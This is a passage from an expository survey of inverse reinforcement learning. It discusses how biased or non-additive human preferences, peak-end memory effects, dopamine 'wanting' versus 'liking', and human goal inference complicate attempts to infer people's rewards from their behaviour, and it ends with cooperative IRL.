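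Hong and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the error in the model for particular biases, but these can be very loose. If a person with two actions and rewards of at most 1 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 while the researcher assumes 0.99, the bound on the KL divergence is 360. For comparison, the divergence between staying in 62% of the time and staying in 12% of the time is 0.7.

Their experimental results were more encouraging than these limits. In several simulated tasks, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the bias grew. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the players were trying to land, and this error shrank as the observer's model came closer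 to how they really played.

This test was fairly easy because the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and each improved model was a mixture of near-perfect play and a network that imitated the ten players. Real progress in psychology is unlikely to move so directly towards the truth.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. With unlimited data, assuming softmax choice leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who goes to the dentist 88% of the time meets this condition, even if their errors don't follow the softmax formula, but the person who gives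 tomorrow half weight doesn't, because they usually stay on the sofa.

This is compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who study how far the inferred reward is from the true one, whereas Skalse and Abate study whether it is correct.

### When a bias helps

A bias can make behaviour more informative if the researcher knows about it. Suppose we know everything in the dentist example except the toothache reward, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −12 and 0. A perfect planner goes to the dentist if the reward is below −3, which splits the range unevenly. Someone who gives tomorrow half weight goes only if it is below −6, which splits the range in half, so their choice reveals as much as a single yes-or-no choice can. But if we already knew the reward was between −6 and 0, the perfect planner's choice would split the range in half, and the other person's would reveal nothing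 because they would always stay in.

Chan and colleagues studied this effect by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. Changing the transition probabilities can model optimism or an illusion of control, changing the discounting can model short-sightedness, and replacing the sum of rewards with a maximum models someone who cares only about the best moment. They simulated each bias at different strengths in 20 small random environments. An observer who knew the bias then tried to identify the true reward among 64 candidates.

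For every bias except one based on how people perceive gains and losses, at least one strength made the reward easier to identify than perfect planning did. With 30 observed steps, a certain degree of optimism worked best. In the researchers' driving example, a perfect planner behind a slower car may merge the same way no matter how much they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed will start to overtake.

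These results show only that a bias can help inference, since the comparison used the best strength of each bias and many other strengths made inference worse. The observer also knew the bias exactly. When the observer instead treated a biased person as a noisy but unbiased planner, its conclusions could be worse than those it would have reached with no observations. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming no bias, which suggests that even a rough psychological model is useful.

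### Known rewards or limits on mistakes

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network on many examples of behaviour for which the researchers already know the reward, then uses it to predict the reward behind new behaviour, without modelling the planner. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. Another arm, trained on the inferred reward, brought the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

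On the mazes from Shah and colleagues' study, the method recovered nearly all the available reward for all 12 kinds of person. This suggests that the earlier method lost much of its accuracy because it learned a planner first and then worked backwards through it.

The training examples have to come from the same kind of people as the new behaviour. Suppose half come from people who give tomorrow half weight and assign toothache a reward of −5, and half from people who don't discount and assign it −2.5. Both groups stay in 62% of the time, and the network is given a new person who does the same. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the prediction approaches the average reward among people who behave this way. That average is −3.75, which is wrong for both groups. If the training examples contained only the first group, the network would predict −5 for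 everyone.

It is also unclear where the known rewards would come from. In the robot experiments, the researchers chose the rewards themselves and used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. Experimenters can set people a goal, as in the delivery experiment, but they would already have to know what people want to label their own goals correctly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that several people share the same reward, and that the researcher can put an upper limit on how much expected return each person loses through mistakes. The method keeps every reward under which each person's loss is within their limit. It needs neither known rewards nor a model of people's biases.

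Suppose we know the other three rewards in the dentist example. Someone who stays in 62% of the time loses 1.24 on average if toothache is worth −5, so we might set the limit on their average loss at 1.25, which allows toothache rewards from about −5 to +0.3. A second person goes to the dentist 88% of the time, and we set their limit at 0.25, which allows rewards from about −5.1 to −2.7. Only rewards from about −5 to −2.7 fit both people, so we can rule out −2.5 even though we never specified how the first person plans.

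The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. If we had set the first person's limit at 1, we would have ruled out the true value of −5. If toothache were really only −2.5 for the first person, we would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the second person's behaviour. The limits rule out the reversed explanation when it implies large mistakes, but they never rule out the explanation that a person wants nothing, because someone with no wants loses nothing by planning badly. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule for picking the reward that best separates the observed people from a policy known to be bad.

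Kim and colleagues tested the method in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. The simulated people shared one goal and differed only in what they knew, with each knowing just one shortcut. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the loss from following the best policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With maximum-entropy IRL it stayed at about 0.55, because that method fitted one reward to everyone's mistakes as well as their good choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often won't know the right limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

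## Whether what people value adds up over time

The planning models in the previous section allow for many kinds of error, but nearly all of them assume that the value of a course of behaviour is its return, the weighted sum of the rewards along the way. They also assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Together, these assumptions mean that a healthy day adds the same amount to the return whether it follows a visit to the dentist or a month in hospital, unless the state records the difference.

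### Which preferences fit

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a strong version of this idea the reward hypothesis. As Richard Sutton put it in 2004, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences fit this description. They consider someone who compares histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

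- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, though they may be indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

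Anyone who satisfies these axioms has a utility u(h) for each whole history and prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The axioms don't restrict how the moments of a history combine. Even so, we can always write u as a sum, by defining the reward for a step t as the change in utility when t follows the history h:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

Assuming that rewards add up over time rules out nothing if the reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far. The restriction comes from requiring the reward to depend on the current step alone.

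For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before two futures can only shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t). Suppose γ = 1 and a coin toss will give someone either a holiday or an ordinary week, one of which must start with an extra day of toothache. The axiom requires the person not to care which one.

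Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward with u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Apart from the upper limit of 1 on γ, the fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, a simpler condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Memorylessness requires that someone who prefers one future to another still prefers it whatever happened before.

Preferences over all possible histories would also remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, leaving only the reward's unit undetermined. They include comparisons that a person's choices never reveal, such as how bad a day of toothache would be after a visit to the dentist.

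### Taking turns

A small example shows what the fifth axiom excludes. On each of two evenings, a parent reads a story to one of two children, Ann or Ben, and wants each child to have one turn. The state is just which evening it is. For a Markov reward to express this goal, both fair plans must have a higher return than both unfair ones. But the two fair plans and the two unfair plans always have the same combined return:

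[r₁(Ann) + r₂(Ben)] + [r₁(Ben) + r₂(Ann)] = [r₁(Ann) + r₂(Ann)] + [r₁(Ben) + r₂(Ben)]

Both sides contain the same four rewards, so the fair plans can't both be better. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the second evening's rewards by the same factor on both sides. The parent's preferences aren't memoryless, since the better choice for the second evening depends on who heard the first story.

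*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this task with two states and two actions. It also gives the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then so is any mixture of the two. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those.

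In small simulated environments, Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random and checked whether a Markov reward could make those policies better than all others. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. Random sets of policies aren't much like human goals, though, so the result doesn't show how often people want something that a Markov reward can't express.

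Abel and colleagues also found that a reward can't express a preference about what someone would do in a state they never reach. Bowling and colleagues don't count such a preference as a goal, because it makes no difference to the history. But people can care about such things, such as whether they would have been brave in a war that never happened.

### More pain preferred to less

Psychologists have found many ways people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the person's goals violate the axioms. The best-known evidence that people don't add up their experiences raises the same question of whether behaviour reveals people's goals.

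In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students used a different hand for each trial, and half of them did the long trial first. They then chose which trial to repeat, although no third trial took place.

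Anyone trying to minimise total pain would choose the short trial, but 22 of the 32 chose the long one. An observer who assumes that people add up reward and make softmax choices with β = 1 would infer that the extra 30 seconds had a total reward of about +0.8, which would mean the students enjoyed holding a hand in cold water. Yet on a scale from 0 to 14, their average discomfort was still between 5 and 6 at the end.

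The researchers explain the choice by the peak-end rule, under which people remember an unpleasant episode as roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. For the 21 students whose pain fell noticeably during the long trial, the average rating was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial scores 8.5 under the rule and the long trial about 6.5. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so the two trials had similar scores, and six chose the short trial and five the long one.

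Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choices. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers call this choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water, though they didn't test this.

### The peak-end rule in other settings

In a second experiment without continuous pain ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, review similar results with unpleasant sounds and medical procedures. Colonoscopy patients' later judgments of how bad the procedure was had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and last pain ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration. For half of the 682 patients in one trial, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra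 minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores correlated with later judgements at 0.58, while the effect of duration was close to zero. But the plain average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The stronger evidence against the idea that people add up moments is therefore that they neglect duration. Averaging would also produce this neglect, since ten minutes of steady pain has the same average as one minute of it.

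The peak-end rule is weaker in everyday life. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, asked 1,889 people how they felt several times a day for four weeks, then asked them to judge their happiness overall. The researchers tested 18 effects of the best and most recent moments, days or weeks, and 10 were significant. People's average rating was the strongest predictor in every analysis. When people were asked to estimate their average response instead, the best and most recent moments had no significant effect.

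These results fit a sum nearly as well as an average, because everyone judged a period of about the same length. Distinguishing the two would require comparing periods of different lengths. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the influence of peaks and ends also fades over a few weeks, and people largely ignore the end when they judge a whole day.

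### When moments should be summed

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he uses both equally. An observer who inferred reward from his choices would conclude that he doesn't mind shocks.

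They then ask how to combine momentary feelings into the total utility of an episode, and propose three axioms:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, doesn't change the total.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The axioms hold exactly when we can rank episodes by a sum over time:

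total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling reported at time t, and v converts reports into amounts that can be added. v never decreases as u(t) increases, and it is zero for a neutral feeling. The conversion is needed because a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4. The order of the moments doesn't matter, and later moments count as much as earlier ones.

Choosing the long cold-water trial violates a condition much weaker than additivity. If we add 30 neutral seconds to the short trial, its total stays the same by the first axiom. Making those seconds painful can't raise the total, by the second axiom. This argument doesn't need the third axiom, which contributes most to making the total a sum. We could therefore reject additivity and still call the choice a mistake.

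People seem to treat pain as adding up over time when they compare experiences side by side. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who saw written pain ratings for a short and a long trial together almost always chose the short one. When they judged such records one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule, which weighs only the worst and final moments.

The third axiom is more controversial, because earlier activities can affect how much someone enjoys a later one. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the axiom applies to feelings, not activities. If tennis makes the walk less pleasant, the person should already report less pleasant feelings during the walk.

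This answer works only for effects that people feel at the time. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) argues that treating periods separately and weighting all times equally both raise philosophical problems. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that feelings are all that matters, and they limit the theory to cases where we have already decided to judge outcomes by how they feel.

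### Improvement and promises

Some preferences violate additivity even when people have all the facts in front of them. Suppose someone dislikes it when life gets worse. They value a series of days at the sum of the days' ratings, minus the size of every drop from one day to the next. They have to choose between two plans for the next two days:

| Plan | Ratings | Sum | Value after a day rated 2 | Value after a day rated 6 |
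|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 2, then 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Declining | 6, then 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

After a bad day they prefer the improving plan, and after a good day they prefer the declining one, because the improving plan would then start with a large drop. This violates memorylessness, but it isn't obviously a mistake. Unlike the peak-end rule, this way of valuing days never makes it better to add a painful day at the end.

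Rewarding improvement itself is harder than it looks. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) consider a runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. If improvements earn a reward and setbacks carry no penalty, the best policy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. If setbacks carry a penalty equal to the reward for improvements, the two cancel, as in potential shaping, and the reward no longer expresses a wish for steady progress.

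Promises make people's preferences depend on the past more directly. Someone who would otherwise rather stay home on Friday may prefer to visit a friend if they have promised to. People may also value keeping a promise to someone who has died, even if nobody ever feels better for it. Adding up people's feelings would leave out the value of keeping that promise, however accurately we measured them.

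One way to distinguish these preferences from a distorted memory is to show the person both courses of events in full and ask again which they prefer. The preference for the long cold-water trial mostly disappears, while someone who cares about a promise will probably still want to keep it. But the test assumes that the informed judgement is the one that counts. The 1993 paper points out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that patients who had experienced both versions of a procedure would generally choose the longer one. The paper leaves open which preference a doctor should follow.

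### Adding history to the state

The standard fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If the state records who heard last night's story, a reward of 1 for choosing the other child expresses the parent's wish for fairness. For the person who dislikes drops, the state only has to include yesterday's rating, and for the promise, it only has to include whether the promise is still outstanding. If no shorter summary is enough, the state can contain the whole history, and the reward r(t; h) then reproduces any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms.

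This is easy for a designer who knows which part of the past matters, but an observer who doesn't know may need far more data. Suppose the observer needs 25 evenings in each state to estimate the parent's choice probabilities to within about 10 percentage points. If only last night matters, there are two states, and the observer needs 50 evenings. If the last ten nights might matter, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the observer needs 25,600 evenings, or about 70 years, even if every state comes up equally often.

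More data wouldn't remove all of the ambiguity either. Potential shaping leaves one free number for each state, so including ten nights of memory in the state adds over a thousand free numbers. Adding history also makes the model harder to refute. When the state is a short description, the observer can check whether the person behaves the same way each time they return to it. But if the state contains the whole history, the person never returns to it, and a reward of 1 for whatever they did fits their behavior perfectly.

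A reward machine is a small set of memory states, such as "no promise", "promise outstanding" and "promise kept", with rules for moving between them and a reward that depends on the current memory state. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes these machines as a compact way to represent some of the rewards that depend on the whole history. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) address how an observer can infer the machine. Learning a machine is difficult even when the learner sees the rewards. *FORM* (2025) states that it quickly becomes infeasible as the number of memory states or relevant events grows, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes many earlier methods as fragile when rewards are noisy.

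More memory doesn't help with every preference. Suppose a parent of two has one ticket to a show and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both, and the preference violates the independence axiom. The modeller could treat tossing a coin as a separate action with its own reward, but would first have to know that the parent cares about how the decision is made.

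Memory also doesn't help with people who disagree with their later selves. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, as a basis for finding a smaller state. One axiom is that people always agree with their future selves once they know what happens next. The hyperbolic discounter who commits to the dentist a day ahead, then wants to stay on the sofa when the evening comes, violates this axiom.

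Abel and Ho list several other goal representations that can express more than a Markov reward, including strict priorities, constraints and settling for "good enough". They consider it an open question which axioms goals should satisfy.

An observer who can add anything to the state can also model a person's mistake as something the person wants. Suppose the state in the cold-water experiment includes the worst pain so far, and the person receives a reward at the end equal to minus the average of the worst and last pain. This reward is Markov, and it correctly favours the long trial. But it also predicts that a typical student offered a towel after 60 seconds would refuse it, since stopping then scores −8.5 and continuing scores about −6.5. If the researchers are right that nobody would refuse the towel, this model explains the choice by attributing to the students a desire they don't have.

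## Inferred reward as a person's motivation

How much it matters that a model gets the cold-water students' desires wrong depends on what we take an inferred reward to be.

A researcher who infers a reward of −5 for a day of toothache could be making any of three claims about the person. The weakest is that the person behaves as if they were maximising a total that includes this number. A stronger claim is that −5 describes a stable preference, so the person would mind toothache just as much if their circumstances changed. The strongest is that the number measures a psychological cause of the person's choices, such as the pain they expect to feel.

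### Prediction, preference and cause

The as-if claim requires only that the model accurately predict choices the researcher didn't use to fit it. The model that assigns a large reward to the gated road in Nottingham does this, even though no driver enjoys the gate.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula from politeness research to AI language models' answers. The task is to tell someone what you think of, for example, a cake they baked. The formula gives weights to being informative, making the listener feel good, and showing the listener how you balance the two. Earlier researchers had fitted it to people's answers. For the language models, the fitted weights predicted new answers with about half the error of random weights, and they shifted in the expected direction when instructions told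 the models to be kind or informative. The weights are a useful summary, but fitting the same formula to people and language models doesn't show that they choose their words for the same reasons.

A stable preference has to keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour. This is much better evidence of a stable preference than a good fit to one set of choices. It is still inconclusive if the treatment changed only a price or a payment, because rewards that differ by potential shaping give the same predictions about a bonus. Changing what an action leads to, as the toothache medicine does, is a harder test.

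Predicting a person's choices isn't enough to show what causes them. Suppose one person gives toothache a reward of −5 because it hurts, and another because it would keep them home from work. Both go to the dentist 88% of the time. If they take a painkiller that stops the pain but leaves them too drowsy to work, the first person will skip the dentist 95% of the time, while the second will still go 88% of the time. The painkiller reveals the difference because it changes one suspected cause, the pain, but not the other, missing work.

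It also helps to measure a motivation separately from the choice it is meant to explain. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* (2023) warns against measuring how much people want something by how hard they will work for it, if the researcher hopes to explain their behaviour. Inferred rewards have the same problem. Saying that someone chose an option because they found it rewarding explains very little if their choices are the only evidence that they found it rewarding.

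### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward. Drugs that block dopamine make animals and people gradually stop pursuing rewards, as if they no longer enjoyed them. Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* how experiments on rats changed his mind.

He and his colleagues needed a measure of pleasure that was separate from eating, so they used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats have some of the same reactions. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food, but they reacted to sweetness as before. When the researchers used an electrode to stimulate the dopamine system, rats became eager to eat but didn't seem to enjoy the food any more than usual.

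Berridge calls these two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, and cues such as the smell of food can trigger it. It differs from wanting in the ordinary sense, which includes a considered judgement that something would be good to have. An addict can feel a strong pull towards a drug while sincerely preferring not to take it.

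In studies of people, too, reducing or blocking dopamine didn't lower ratings of how much they liked food, cocaine or heroin, but it did lower ratings of how much they wanted more. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions, such as compulsive gambling or shopping. They don't seem to get more pleasure from these activities, and the compulsions typically weaken when doctors lower the dose.

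An observer who watched one of these patients gamble would infer a high reward for gambling. This reward would predict the patient's behaviour well while the dose stayed the same. It would fail as a stable preference when the dose changed, unless the observer had included the dose in the state. It would also be wrong as a measure of the patient's enjoyment at any dose.

People may not notice their own motivation. Berridge describes cocaine addicts who chose cocaine infusions over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel. If someone did this 88% of the time, an observer assuming β = 1 would infer that the drug's reward was 2 higher than the salt water's, although the person reported no difference. In another experiment, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to be aware of them. They then drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it than people who had seen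 neutral faces, but their mood ratings didn't change.

Liking can also occur without much wanting. Some people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease rate the taste of ice cream as being as pleasant as other people do, but attach little value to pleasures in general. Someone who inferred these people's rewards from their choices could easily conclude that they don't enjoy anything.

These examples are unusual, and they don't show that choice is generally a poor guide to enjoyment. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019), wanting and liking should normally rise and fall together, with addiction the most prominent exception. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that a single specification of a goal explains both why animals seek it and how they feel when they get it. This would be efficient, since genes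 would have to specify each goal only once. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in ordinary circumstances, but drugs or strong cues could still separate them. Even ordinary cues can have some effect. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (2022) cites experiments in which cues for chocolate or cigarettes led people to consume more when they had already had their fill.

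### Pleasure or relief

Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so they also don't show whether someone is pursuing something pleasant or escaping something unpleasant. A person who always eats when hungry might get +3 from eating and 0 from staying hungry, or 0 from eating and −3 from staying hungry.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists favoured the second kind of explanation. They thought of hunger and thirst as "drives", unpleasant states that push an animal to act, and of reward as the relief when those states end. Berridge explains that most researchers later turned to theories in which the reward itself attracts the animal.

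Researchers can test whether hunger is unpleasant by stimulating neurons that make a mouse eat. In one study, mice later avoided a flavour they had tasted during the stimulation, which suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant. In another, mice worked to switch on the same kind of neurons. Berridge concludes that appetite can occur without unpleasantness, though he accepts that intense hunger feels bad. Someone observing an ordinary meal cannot run this test, so a reward of +3 for eating could mean enjoyment, relief or both.

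### Getting vaccinated to avoid flu

People also choose many things that they neither enjoy nor feel drawn to. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch flu. He argues that IRL is likely to misunderstand her. His argument has five steps:

1. People value many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. Miriam values being vaccinated because she believes it makes flu less likely.
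2. In human psychology, reward is basic and value is computed from it. People experience some things as good or bad, and work out the value of other things by predicting their long-term effects.
3. Choices depend on this computed value, so value is what they reveal.
4. IRL researchers usually treat a person's reward function as the same thing as their utility function, which records how much they prefer one outcome to another.
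5. A utility function can't represent the fact that someone wants one thing because of another.

He concludes that IRL infers people's preferences but wrongly treats them as the rewards that produced those preferences. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated may decide that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This gets her psychology wrong and gives the observer no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. An agent acting on such a reward could also pursue the means and neglect the end, as in the three-state problem.

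De Font-Reaulx is especially concerned with wants that people have never had a chance to reveal. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. He couldn't infer this from a list of preferences without reasons unless someone had already observed a choice involving a scorpion.

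His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't], summing over the outcomes x that o affects

Suppose the injection itself has a reward of −1 because it makes Miriam's arm sore, and flu has a reward of −10. She thinks vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. The value of vaccination is then −1 + 0.2 × 10 = +1, and with β = 1 she gets vaccinated 73% of the time.

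Whether IRL gets Miriam's motivation wrong depends on the MDP. If its only outcomes are "vaccinated" and "not vaccinated", the observer has to give vaccination a reward 1 higher, as if Miriam liked injections. But the observer can also include flu as a later state, with a probability of 10% if she is vaccinated and 30% if she is not. If they know that the injection has a reward of −1, they can then infer the correct reward of −10 for flu. The +1 is now the difference between the values of the two actions, not a reward. De Font-Reaulx accepts that the world models in model-based reinforcement learning provide the basic tools for representing such relations.

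The fourth step of his argument is therefore a criticism of how people use IRL, not of anything IRL requires. The third step is too strong if it means that choices reveal nothing about reward, because an observer with a good model of the world can infer reward from value, at least in part.

A detailed model still isn't enough if the data are ambiguous. At least three versions of Miriam would get vaccinated 73% of the time:

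| Miriam | Normally | If she knows she is already immune | After learning that the risk falls from 30% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu is −10, and she knows the true risks | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Likes being vaccinated (+1) and doesn't mind flu | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Flu is −6.7, and she thinks the vaccine always works | 73% | 27% | 58% |

Observing Miriam when she is already immune would show whether she likes being vaccinated, and giving her accurate information about the vaccine would show whether she had a false belief about it. Without such changes, or other evidence about what she believes and wants, including flu in the MDP lets the observer represent the right explanation but doesn't make the observer choose it.

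Part of de Font-Reaulx's criticism applies even to a detailed model. The observer has to stop adding detail somewhere, and whatever is at the end of the model will look like something Miriam values for itself. Perhaps she minds flu only because it is painful and would make her miss work. The observer can add pain and work to the model, but can then ask why she cares about work.

His second step is also open to doubt because it assumes a single basic reward. Berridge's findings suggest that "wanting", "liking" and considered desire can each favour a different option. De Font-Reaulx himself says that pleasure and pain are empirically implausible as the basic reward. If several processes compete to control a person's choices, the brain may have no single reward function for IRL to find, even if one function summarises the choices well.

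### How people read one another

People routinely explain each other's actions by inferring the goals and beliefs behind them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people do this much as Bayesian IRL does, by favouring the goals that would make the observed actions likely.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" moving around a grid that contained a wall and three possible destinations. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was to be the alien's goal. Sometimes the wall had a gap. If an alien walked around the wall anyway, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a destination it could have reached more quickly through the gap.

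As in the dentist example, suppose the alien is equally likely to want A or B. The two routes are equally good for reaching A, but going around adds two steps on the way to B. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, an alien that wants A goes around half the time, and one that wants B does so 12% of the time. So if the alien goes around, it is about four times as likely to want A as B.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer part of each path and judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which route it would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared the average judgements with three inverse planning models and a simple rule that looked only at the alien's last move. These are the correlations:

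| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The highest correlations are impressive, but the simple rule did almost as well as inverse planning in the first two experiments. The best evidence against the rule in those experiments comes from moments when the last move fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had ignored the gap earlier, while the rule gave the two about the same rating.

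The third experiment is more convincing. When an alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way place from different starting points, people predicted that it would go there again. Only the model that allowed for a stop on the way matched these predictions well. However, the experiment didn't test whether people thought the alien valued the stop for itself or as a means to something else, the distinction that matters for Miriam.

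No single model was best in all three experiments, so a theory of how people infer goals also has to explain which kinds of goal they consider in each situation. The tasks were also simple, and the instructions told participants that the moving shapes were intelligent.

A related theory, the naive utility calculus, holds that people explain actions by a balance of costs and rewards. Liu (2021) describes cost and reward as separable causes in this theory. If someone crosses town in the rain to see a dentist, we infer that they care a lot about their teeth. If they don't go, they may care less, or they may find the journey harder. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children assume by age five that people plan their actions to get the most utility, but it is less clear what infants assume.

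This research is evidence about how people interpret each other's behaviour. Their interpretations might be right, or they might rely on a shared, useful simplification that overlooks habits, false beliefs and "wanting" without liking. Agreement with human judgement therefore can't establish that an inferred reward causes someone's behaviour. It does show that people infer goals by inverting a plan naturally enough that a machine using the same method might reach conclusions they would recognise.

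People also recognise goals that concern someone else. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning to model how observers tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another agent, such as one trying to get up a hill. To help someone, the helper has to work out what they want and also want them to get it.

### Getting coffee for someone else

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward it infers from a person. For example, someone's behaviour in the morning may show that they want coffee. If the robot adopted this reward, it would try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee.

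"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot always tries to increase the person's reward, so its objective stays fixed while its beliefs about that reward change.

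The game also changes what the person should do. Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but making coffee as quickly as possible is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. It would be better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

In a second example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

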